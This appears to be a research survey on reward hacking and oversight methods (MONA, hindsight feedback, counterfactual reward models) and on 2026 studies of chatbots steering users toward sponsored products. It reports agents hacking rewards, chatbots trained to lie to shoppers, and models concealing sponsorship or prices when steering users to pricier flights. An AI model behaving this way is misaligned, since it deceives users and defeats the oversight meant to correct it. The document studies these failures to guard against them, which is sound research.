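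In early 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it for the systems of that time, whose mistakes developers could mostly detect and correct. They proposed it for more capable systems, and for special cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### How outcomes can creep back into approval

The overseer may put great effort into predicting an action's results, but should not base approval on the actual results. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

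| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose merits the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a hack to succeed and not mention it |
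| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Is the same as ordinary training |

In a test of a version of the fourth method on the loan task, a frozen model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the score for its decision became the approval for the summary. The hack returned even though the agent received no later reward. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the answer that matched the applicant's nationality.

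In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) asked whether a trained model could supply the approval. Using the original team's released data, Heath reported hacking in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none with MONA, where 99.9% of runs showed the intended behaviour. Heath reran only a simpler version of the experiment, so these figures are not an independent replication.

The approval in the original experiment came from a perfect policy, which real overseers don't have. Heath replaced that policy with two classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the other the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs.

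Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about the method. The classifiers also need examples of hacking to learn from, but MONA's main attraction is that it works when nobody can recognise the hack.

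### Feedback after a simulated purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study shopping chatbots whose users usually rate the service at the end of the chat, before receiving the product. The rating therefore reflects what the chatbot has led them to expect.

They call this expectation foresight value and contrast it with hindsight value:

Foresight value = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], over future steps, with states drawn from the person's own predictions

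Hindsight value = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], over steps up to now, with states drawn from the real environment

A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing the person's predictions, but to raise the hindsight value it must change what the person does, such as what they buy.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one has it and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie, while feedback after delivery favours the truth, because the lie has by then led to an unsuitable purchase worth −1.

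The lie is a case of deceptive inflation, but it misleads the customer about the future, whereas Lang and colleagues' evaluator misjudges what has already happened.

Liang and colleagues prove that waiting longer makes the comparison between two chatbots more accurate. If the evaluator waits N steps, the measured difference in value is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that people can accurately judge every reward they have received so far.

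Exposing people to real bad purchases would be costly and raise ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues used a large language model to simulate a customer. The simulated customer talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy from each, and said which service was better. For RLHS, it learned something about the outcome of its decisions before comparing the services. The table compares chatbots trained on each kind of feedback, using three training algorithms. PPO uses a reward model, while DPO and SimPO train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1.

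| Algorithm | Immediate feedback: rating / utility | Hindsight feedback: rating / utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.97 / −0.71 | 0.41 / 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.95 / −0.51 | 0.35 / 0.18 |
| SimPO | 0.94 / −0.49 | 0.37 / 0.16 |

Customers gave the PPO chatbot trained on immediate feedback almost perfect ratings, but its utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. Hindsight feedback raised utility to 0.18. This is a large improvement but still a modest result, because customers who bought nothing would have scored 0.

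### Partial and oracle hindsight

The hindsight in the table is partial, so the customer received only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product met their requirement. In a second version, oracle hindsight, the customer received what Liang and colleagues call the full set of hindsight information. They don't say whether this includes the products the customer rejected, but their appendix suggests that it does, because they attribute a failure there to partial hindsight's lack of information about the other items.

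In that example, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both have them. Option C costs $584, but its description doesn't mention the racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only option A was suitable, and the customer bought it.

The utility measure does penalise this. When price matters to the customer and the product is suitable, utility is

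price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid,

which here is 770/950, or about 0.81. Recommending B would have earned 1. The measure therefore takes a rejected alternative into account, which the other outcome scores in these experiments don't do.

But the customer's feedback may not reflect the missing 0.19. After delivery, the customer finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. The proof's assumption fails because the customer can't judge a reward that depends on B's price without knowing that B was suitable. The chatbot can then learn to avoid false claims about A while still leaving out B.

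Oracle hindsight could close this gap in a simulated shop, where the designers set every product's price and features. Nobody could provide full oracle hindsight for supplier contracts, because B's performance would remain unknown.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Both were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other.

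Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
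| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within the range of chance with about 100 people per group. A company that collected only these ratings would have had no sign that one chatbot was leaving its customers much worse off. The first chatbot's rate of false statements across the ten scenarios was 80%, and the second's was zero.

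The differences in the other three measures were statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same scenario often read the same text. The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios in which to compare the chatbots. The participants also had been assigned a requirement to meet and weren't spending their own money.

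"Regret rate" here measures only how often buyers returned the product. Someone who paid $950 for a suitable dishwasher and never learned about the one for $770 would have no reason to return it, although their regret in the ordinary sense is $180.

People who bought nothing received no further information, so neither their second rating nor the regret rate would show if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable. Utility wouldn't show it either, because it is 0 for anyone who buys nothing, even when a good product was available. This is the selective labels problem again, and it could favour a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases.

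A separate check supports the use of a simulated customer in training. Thirty people judged each of ten pairs of store conversations, and the language model's judgment matched the majority's on all ten. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten pairs is a small sample. A model that matched the majority 90% of the time would match it on all ten pairs in about a third of such tests.

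### Which remedy suits which problem

Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS. They classify telling users what they want to hear as a single-step hack, which MONA isn't meant to solve, and cite the loan experiment with the frozen model as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to give feedback before the outcome and to address single-step hacks by making the overseer better at judging the work.

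In both the loan experiment and RLHS, another model acts on what the agent wrote, and the agent's reward depends on the outcome. The agent can therefore learn to steer the other model towards an outcome that scores well. The dishwasher purchase looks like a mild case of this, because the chatbot guided the customer to a product that would pass the later check and concealed a better one.

But in RLHS, the simulation supplied the facts about the product, and the chatbot couldn't alter them. The programming environment lacked this safeguard. The agent wrote the tests that later measured its own success, so feedback given after the results would have rewarded the hack.

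The two methods also make different assumptions about who gives feedback before the outcome. MONA assumes an overseer who understands the task well enough to predict an action's results. The shopper knows little beyond what the chatbot has said, so using MONA with the shopper as overseer would reward the same lies. An overseer with the full product list could reject those lies before the sale.

The table shows how this reasoning would apply to a purchasing agent that signs with A, worth 70, when B would have been worth 90. Neither group tested these cases.

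| What the agent did | Approval before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a lenient checklist so that faulty deliveries would pass | Doesn't reward the later high scores | Rewards the agent, because the deliveries pass |
| Falsely said that A's price included maintenance | Rewards the agent if the overseer believes it | Penalises the agent once the maintenance bill arrives |
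| Left B off the shortlist | Rewards the agent if the overseer hasn't heard of B | Rewards the agent, because 70 is a decent result |

A company could use approval for steps that affect how it will measure success, and hindsight for claims it can check later. It would need to keep the later checks from influencing the approval of those steps. Neither experiment shows how well this combination would work.

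The combination would also leave B's value unknown. Approval at least lets an overseer who knows about B predict its value without buying from it and compare that prediction with the one for A. But the prediction may be the mistaken 55, and a MONA agent that follows it will keep choosing A. Feedback after the outcome would confirm that A brought 70 each time, and neither record would correct the estimate for B.

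## Reward models built on counterfactual comparisons

An overseer's estimate of B, whether it is 55 or 90, often reaches the agent through a reward model. Researchers describe several recent reward models as causal or counterfactual, but they use these words for two different questions. One is how an answer's score would change if an irrelevant feature, such as its length, were different. The other is how an action compares with the agent's alternatives. Only the comparison with alternatives can show whether the agent should have signed with A.

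### The same answer at a different length

People who compare answers often favour long ones, or ones that agree with them, regardless of quality. A reward model trained on their choices then rewards length and agreement, and the language model learns to produce both. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw this as a causal graph. T is the prompt together with the answer, R is the true reward, and L is the label that records which answer a person preferred. Ideally, only R would determine L, but because people's labels are biased, a spurious factor Z, such as length, also has an arrow to L.

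The reward model r should ignore Z. Wang and colleagues express this as a condition called counterfactual invariance:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had been z. If Z is length, a 300-word report on a purchase must score the same as the 100-word report that the agent could have written about it.

Training on this condition directly would take pairs of answers that differ only in Z, and these are hard to make. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition that follows from it, which is that the scores must be statistically independent of Z. They sort the answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between bins:

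loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))] + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The first term is the usual loss, which is small when the preferred answer scores higher. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. Pₘ is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

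A reward model's scores can be independent of length without being invariant to it. Suppose half the reports in each bin concern metal parts and half concern plastic ones. A reward model could give 1 to short reports on metal and long reports on plastic, and 0 to the rest. Half the reports in every bin would then score 1, so there would be no penalty, yet changing any report from short to long, or from long to short, would flip its score.

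In one test, Wang and colleagues planted a bias by putting "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the trained language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers to 92.7% of the test questions. The simple penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and a variant that applies the penalty to preferred and rejected answers separately reduced it to 19.8%. But the variant did worse than both other methods when the researchers planted a link between a film review's topic and its verdict. The model trained with it classified about 59% of reviews correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary method and 88% for the simple penalty.

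### Separating the features without naming them

To use the penalty, a developer must name the bias in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their encoder splits the language model's numerical summary of a prompt and answer into a "causal" part that determines the score and a "non-causal" part that should hold everything irrelevant. A second model predicts from the non-causal part which answer people preferred, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail. Other terms in the training objective limit how much information each part carries and require the two together to reproduce the original summary.

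The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer the dataset marks as better. In the dialogue tests, Yang and colleagues had inserted a prefix much like the one above.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Penalty on a named bias | Factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as the training data | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
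| Dialogue with planted prefix, same source | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with planted prefix, other sources | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% |

The factored model's scores also varied less with length, with a standard deviation across length groups of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the penalty. A language model trained on the factored model's scores solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems from the familiar sources, while one trained on an ordinary reward model's scores solved 67.8%.

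These results are better than the training objective would suggest. A prefix that usually marks the preferred answer helps predict people's choices, so the objective favors keeping it in the causal part, and the second predictor favors removing it from the other part. "Causal" here means little more than useful for predicting the label, so flattery would also count as causal if people reliably prefer it.

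Neither method assigns a value to a rejected action. A reward model that perfectly satisfied the invariance condition would give "signed with A" the same score in a short report and a long one, and both scores would be high if the raters had never heard of B. The length penalty could also discourage an agent from disclosing rejected options, because a report that lists B and C and explains why the agent rejected them is longer than one that leaves them out, and the penalty keeps longer reports from scoring higher on average.

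### Credit for one member of a team

Comparing an action with its alternatives is an older idea, which researchers developed for teams of agents that share a single reward. The shared reward doesn't show what each agent contributed. In 1999, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proposed rewarding each agent by roughly the change in the team's result that would have followed if the agent "had never existed", and called this the wonderful life utility. A more general version, the difference reward, replaces the agent's action with a default action:

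Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)),

where u is the joint action of the whole team, u₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ the default for agent i.

Suppose the purchasing agent works with another agent that arranges deliveries. With the deliveries held fixed, signing with A brings 70, B 90 and C 40. If the default is to buy nothing, which is worth 0, signing with A earns a difference reward of 70. If the default is C, it earns 30, and if the default is B, it earns −20. The default doesn't affect which action earns the most in training, because the same amount is subtracted whatever the agent does. But an evaluator who treats a positive reward as a sign of a good decision will judge the choice of A good or bad depending on the default.

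Computing a difference reward usually takes a simulator, which has to supply the team's result under the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a learned critic, a network that predicts the value of any joint action, and replaced the default with an average over the agent's own policy:

Advᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ ∣ τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)), summed over agent i's possible actions u′ᵢ.

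Here τᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far. The subtracted average is the counterfactual baseline, and the method is called COMA. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* earlier used the same comparison with an average action and called it aristocrat utility. In battles from the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a limited view, COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods that combine a policy with a critic.

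The formula is the ordinary advantage with the other agents' actions held fixed. Like the advantage of a single step, it therefore gives no weight to a supplier the agent never uses.

### Three ways to read a preference

When people compare two runs, their choices may already reflect alternatives that they have in mind. How much a reward model can learn from this depends on what its designer assumes about how people choose. The usual formula is

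P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂)).

Most work takes the score to be the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the part of the run that the person sees. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret, with a minus sign because people prefer less of it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed the bootstrapped return, which adds the value that the person expects to follow. For a segment that ends in situation s_T, the three scores are:

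- **Partial return:** Σ rₜ
- **Negative regret:** −Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]
- **Bootstrapped return:** Σ rₜ + V(s_T)

V\* and Q\* are values under the best possible policy, while V is whatever the person believes the future is worth.

Suppose an evaluator compares two purchasing runs, each cut off just after the agent has picked a supplier and paid a fee of 5. In the first run, the agent picked supplier A, which will still bring in 75, for a total of 70 after the fee. It passed over supplier B, which would have brought a total of 90. In the second run, the company needed a rarer part, and the agent picked the best supplier available, which will still bring in 55, for a total of only 50.

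| Score | First run | Second run | Preferred run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| Bootstrapped return | −5 + 75 = 70 | −5 + 55 = 50 | First |
| Regret | 90 − 70 = 20 | 50 − 50 = 0 | Second |

If a difference of 10 counts as one unit in the formula, the bootstrapped return gives an 88% chance that the evaluator prefers the first run, and regret gives an 88% chance that they prefer the second.

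Regret and the bootstrapped return disagree here because the runs start from different situations. If both runs start from the same situation, nothing depends on chance, and the evaluator's expectations are correct, the two scores differ only by a constant, so they give the same ranking. If the runs are also complete, partial return gives that ranking too. This covers the common case in which a person compares two finished answers to the same prompt. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models on preferences can be derived from either partial return or regret.

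The partial return and regret models also differ when outcomes are random. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action brings 0, and a risky one loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. People who always prefer the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, with either prize, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which action is better. People who always prefer lower regret will choose the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the risky one would have won.

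Knox and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this second kind always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. But judging a gamble without regard to its result takes discipline, and Baron and Hershey's participants mostly failed to do it.

Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes of a delivery van on a grid, and the final data held 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The reported prediction errors imply that the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. When there was little data, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with partial return. However, the participants had practised the game and learned its payoffs in dollars, and nothing in it depended on chance, so the study doesn't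 show how people compare gambles or choices among unfamiliar suppliers.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to the steps of a language model's reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have written instead. They define regret as

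V\*(s) − Q^μ(s, a),

where μ is the policy that produced the run. Knox and colleagues assume perfect decisions after the step, a difference that *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) had already pointed out. Suppose an agent opens talks with B, which would bring 90 if it negotiated well, but it negotiates badly and gets 60. Opening the talks has a regret of 0 by Knox and colleagues' definition and 30 by the newer one.

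Kim and colleagues show that regret, as they define it, equals the negative of the progress advantage plus a term for how far the recorded policy later departs from the best one. Their training method consistently improved results on mathematical problems and human preference data. The method still relies on the alternatives people imagine, so a supplier nobody has thought of has no effect on it.

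### When the evaluator is wrong about the best policy

Regret is measured against the best policy, but people can only compare a choice with the policy they believe is best. Marklund and Van Roy argue that regret-based learning fails when this belief is mistaken. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. An evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a step to the left. If the learning algorithm has a correct model of the grid and is designed on the assumption that the evaluator does too, it can fit this preference only by inferring that the evaluator wants something at the left edge.

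The same could happen with suppliers. Suppose an evaluator prefers A to B because they wrongly believe that A's contract includes maintenance worth another 40. A learner given the real terms would infer that the evaluator likes A for its own sake, and an agent trained on that reward would keep choosing A. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing what people want with what they think will get it leads to very poor results.

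With the bootstrapped return, the mistaken 40 goes into V, the expected later value, while the learned reward r still reflects that the evaluator cares about money. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if people choose in this way, r ranks outcomes correctly even when V is wrong. In a simulation, two artificial evaluators wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the shared goal from either evaluator's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

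The method needs a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, and learning is even slower when the expected later values are large. It also depends on people choosing by the bootstrapped return. If they choose by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, all three models can infer the wrong goal. Even when the method works, it doesn't correct the evaluator's false belief about A. Knowing that the company wants money leads to a contract with B only if the agent or someone else finds out what B is worth.

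An evaluator can understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. An evaluator who expects perfect driving prefers the short road, and a car that learns this preference but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In an experiment, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, evaluators who assumed the agent was optimal often ended up with a worse agent than evaluators with realistic expectations. By this reasoning, A could be the right choice for an agent that would mishandle the talks with B, even though A would count as a mistake if regret were measured against perfect play.

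### When the evaluator has the wrong list of options

To compare a choice with its alternatives, an evaluator must assume a set of options, and that assumption can be wrong too. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study a robot that infers what a person wants by watching them choose. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

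The robot's inference uses the formula

P(c ∣ C) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)), summed over all options c′ in C,

where C is the option set and β measures how reliably the chooser picks better options. An evaluator can use the same formula to judge an agent. Suppose the evaluator knows only about A, worth 70, and C, worth 40. Choosing A then looks optimal, with a regret of 0 instead of 20. The table shows what happens if the evaluator starts with even odds that the agent chooses well (with β = 0.1) or at random, and then sees it buy from A ten times in a row.

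| | Evaluator lists A and C | Evaluator lists A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good agent picks A | 95% | 12% |
| Chance that a random agent picks A | 50% | 33% |
| Odds after ten purchases from A | 630 to 1 that it chooses well | 31,000 to 1 that it chooses at random |

More purchases only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong answer if it has the short list. An evaluator with the full list should consider a third explanation, because an agent that always favours A fits the record better than one that chooses at random.

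Freedman and colleagues used small grid maps to simulate five kinds of mismatch between a person's real options and the robot's list of them. The median loss was zero for every kind. The mean loss was about 2.1 for the worst kind and 0.2 or less for the others. In the worst kind, the best option was on the robot's list but not open to the person, and the person also had options missing from the list. A few extreme cases accounted for most of the mean loss for that kind. In the most extreme case, the person's choice was the poorest option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

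In the supplier example, the best option is missing from the evaluator's list, so the example falls outside the five kinds. Freedman and colleagues exclude this case, reasoning that the person would choose the missing option and the robot would then see a choice it had thought impossible. This assumes that the person picks the best available option. An agent that passes over B, the missing option, and signs with A gives the evaluator no such warning, because A is on the list.

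Their results suggest that it is safer to assume too many options than too few. An evaluator judging a purchasing agent would therefore look for suppliers beyond those on the agent's shortlist. But as in the peanuts example, a list can also be too long. If B had no spare capacity that month, an evaluator who includes it will assign the agent a regret of 20 for missing a contract it could not have signed. The evaluator therefore has to check whether B would have accepted the order, and whether the agent could have found B with the tools and time it had.

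## Experiments with AI advisers whose users cannot see the alternatives

Someone who asks a chatbot for a flight or a book usually gets the list of options from the chatbot. If the company running it earns more from some products than from others, it has a motive to steer users toward those products. Users can't easily tell when this happens, because the chatbot may leave out a better option or describe it unfavourably. In 2026 researchers studied this steering in three ways. Experiments with human shoppers show whether it changes what people choose. Tests of models whose instructions favoured a sponsor show only what an adviser will do when a company asks it to steer users. Audits examine commercial products in actual use.

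### Choosing a book with a persuading chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that looked up five books at a time and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

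The chatbot came in four versions. The neutral version showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's wording to describe every book. The persuading version had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored book. The labelled version had the same instructions, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label. The concealing version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

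| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Persuading, with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Persuading, with concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

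Picking at random would have led to a sponsored book 20% of the time. The neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from search, so the increase in sponsored choices came from the persuasion rather than the chat format. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, so at least a third of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot chose a sponsored book but would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

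The label lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label may do nothing or may help somewhat. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled and concealing versions two weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two rounds are slightly less reliable. Even with a label and a warning, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as with the neutral chatbot.

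The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The low scores come mostly from those zeros. People who noticed a bias in the persuading chatbot were right about 80% of the books they named. Even with the label, 60% of participants reported no bias. The researchers suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

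Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive because it had to tone down its pitch. It still raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot, and fewer than one in six people noticed any bias.

### Talking down the alternatives

The persuading chatbot rarely lied. Clearly false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest. The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation. It added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 points), and more often described them flatly, without giving a reason to read them (42 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

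Caveats about the unsponsored books and flat descriptions of them were also the two tactics that best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book, ahead of tailoring the pitch to the person's tastes. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were easier to persuade. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who checks only an adviser's claims about the chosen product will miss much of the steering. The evaluator also has to compare those claims with the adviser's descriptions of the products the user turned down.

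### What keeping the book shows

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real conviction, because people who had merely given in should have readily taken the dollar.

That is a reasonable inference about how people felt, but they were choosing between the book and a dollar, not between the book and the other books. Suppose the five books on offer are worth $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 to a reader. If the chatbot steers the reader to the $3 book, they will keep it rather than take the dollar, just as they would have kept the $6 book. Neither the reader nor the researchers can see the $3 of regret.

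The chatbot's praise may also have raised the value people expected from a book they hadn't read. Ratings given before delivery in RLHS's shopping study had the same weakness. In the e-book study, no one could check later, because the researchers found after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver the books. They paid participants the price of the book instead.

But the experiment didn't show that people got worse books either. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as good as the others on average, which in the example means $4. A chatbot that steers readers to a random book costs them $2 on average if they would have found the $6 book on their own, and nothing if they can't tell the books apart, because they would have averaged $4 anyway. The study doesn't measure which kind of reader is more typical. People were about as confident that the book suited them after search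 (3.85 out of 5) as after persuasion (3.79). Outside the experiment, sponsorship isn't random, and a seller may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced.

The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuading versions and by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, which had described all the books alike. The 1-point drop after search was not significant. Some of the drop may therefore reflect annoyance at the promotion, because participants had learned nothing new about the books they had passed over.

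### Flights at about twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose a case where the sponsored option is clearly worse, unlike a sponsored book, whose value depends on the reader's taste. They gave language models two flights on the same route and date, with the sponsored one nearly twice as expensive as the other. The operator asked the model to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to it. The user didn't know what flights existed and asked for a recommendation.

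Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to users who seemed well off 64% of the time and to users who seemed poor 49% of the time. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

Wu and colleagues used no human participants and instructed the models to favour the sponsor. The rates therefore measure how readily a model puts the operator's interest above the user's, not how often it would favour a sponsor unprompted. When the researchers told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

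In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as an unwanted interruption, but a user who can't see the alternatives may benefit from hearing about one if they get the facts needed to compare the flights. The models stated no false facts about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored one, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Leaving out an unfavourable price can make the user overrate the flight, an effect called deceptive inflation.

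Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much users lose when a model is swayed by sales phrases that sellers add to their listings, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They gave a model two matched products, added a phrase to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested six kinds of phrase, and for each one the model chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price increase that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the phrase. For $100 headphones, that means overpaying by between $1.60 and $21.40, a range that a count of choices at equal prices would have missed.

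### Asking for a table first

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

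| Request added to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

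Asking for a table worked best, but that prompt also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The instruction alone achieved most of the reduction in sponsored recommendations. Adding the table reduced them further for some models. GPT-4o, for example, recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time with the price instruction alone and never with both. Maier and colleagues did not test the table without the instruction, so the table's separate effect is unknown.

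A table should help for two reasons. Each part of a language model's answer depends on what it has already written, so a model that has just written $600 next to $1,350 can't easily present the more expensive flight as the natural choice. The table also shows the user the rejected alternative, so if the model recommends the $1,350 flight anyway, the user can see that it costs $750 more. The experiment tested only the model's recommendation, so it doesn't show how well people use such tables.

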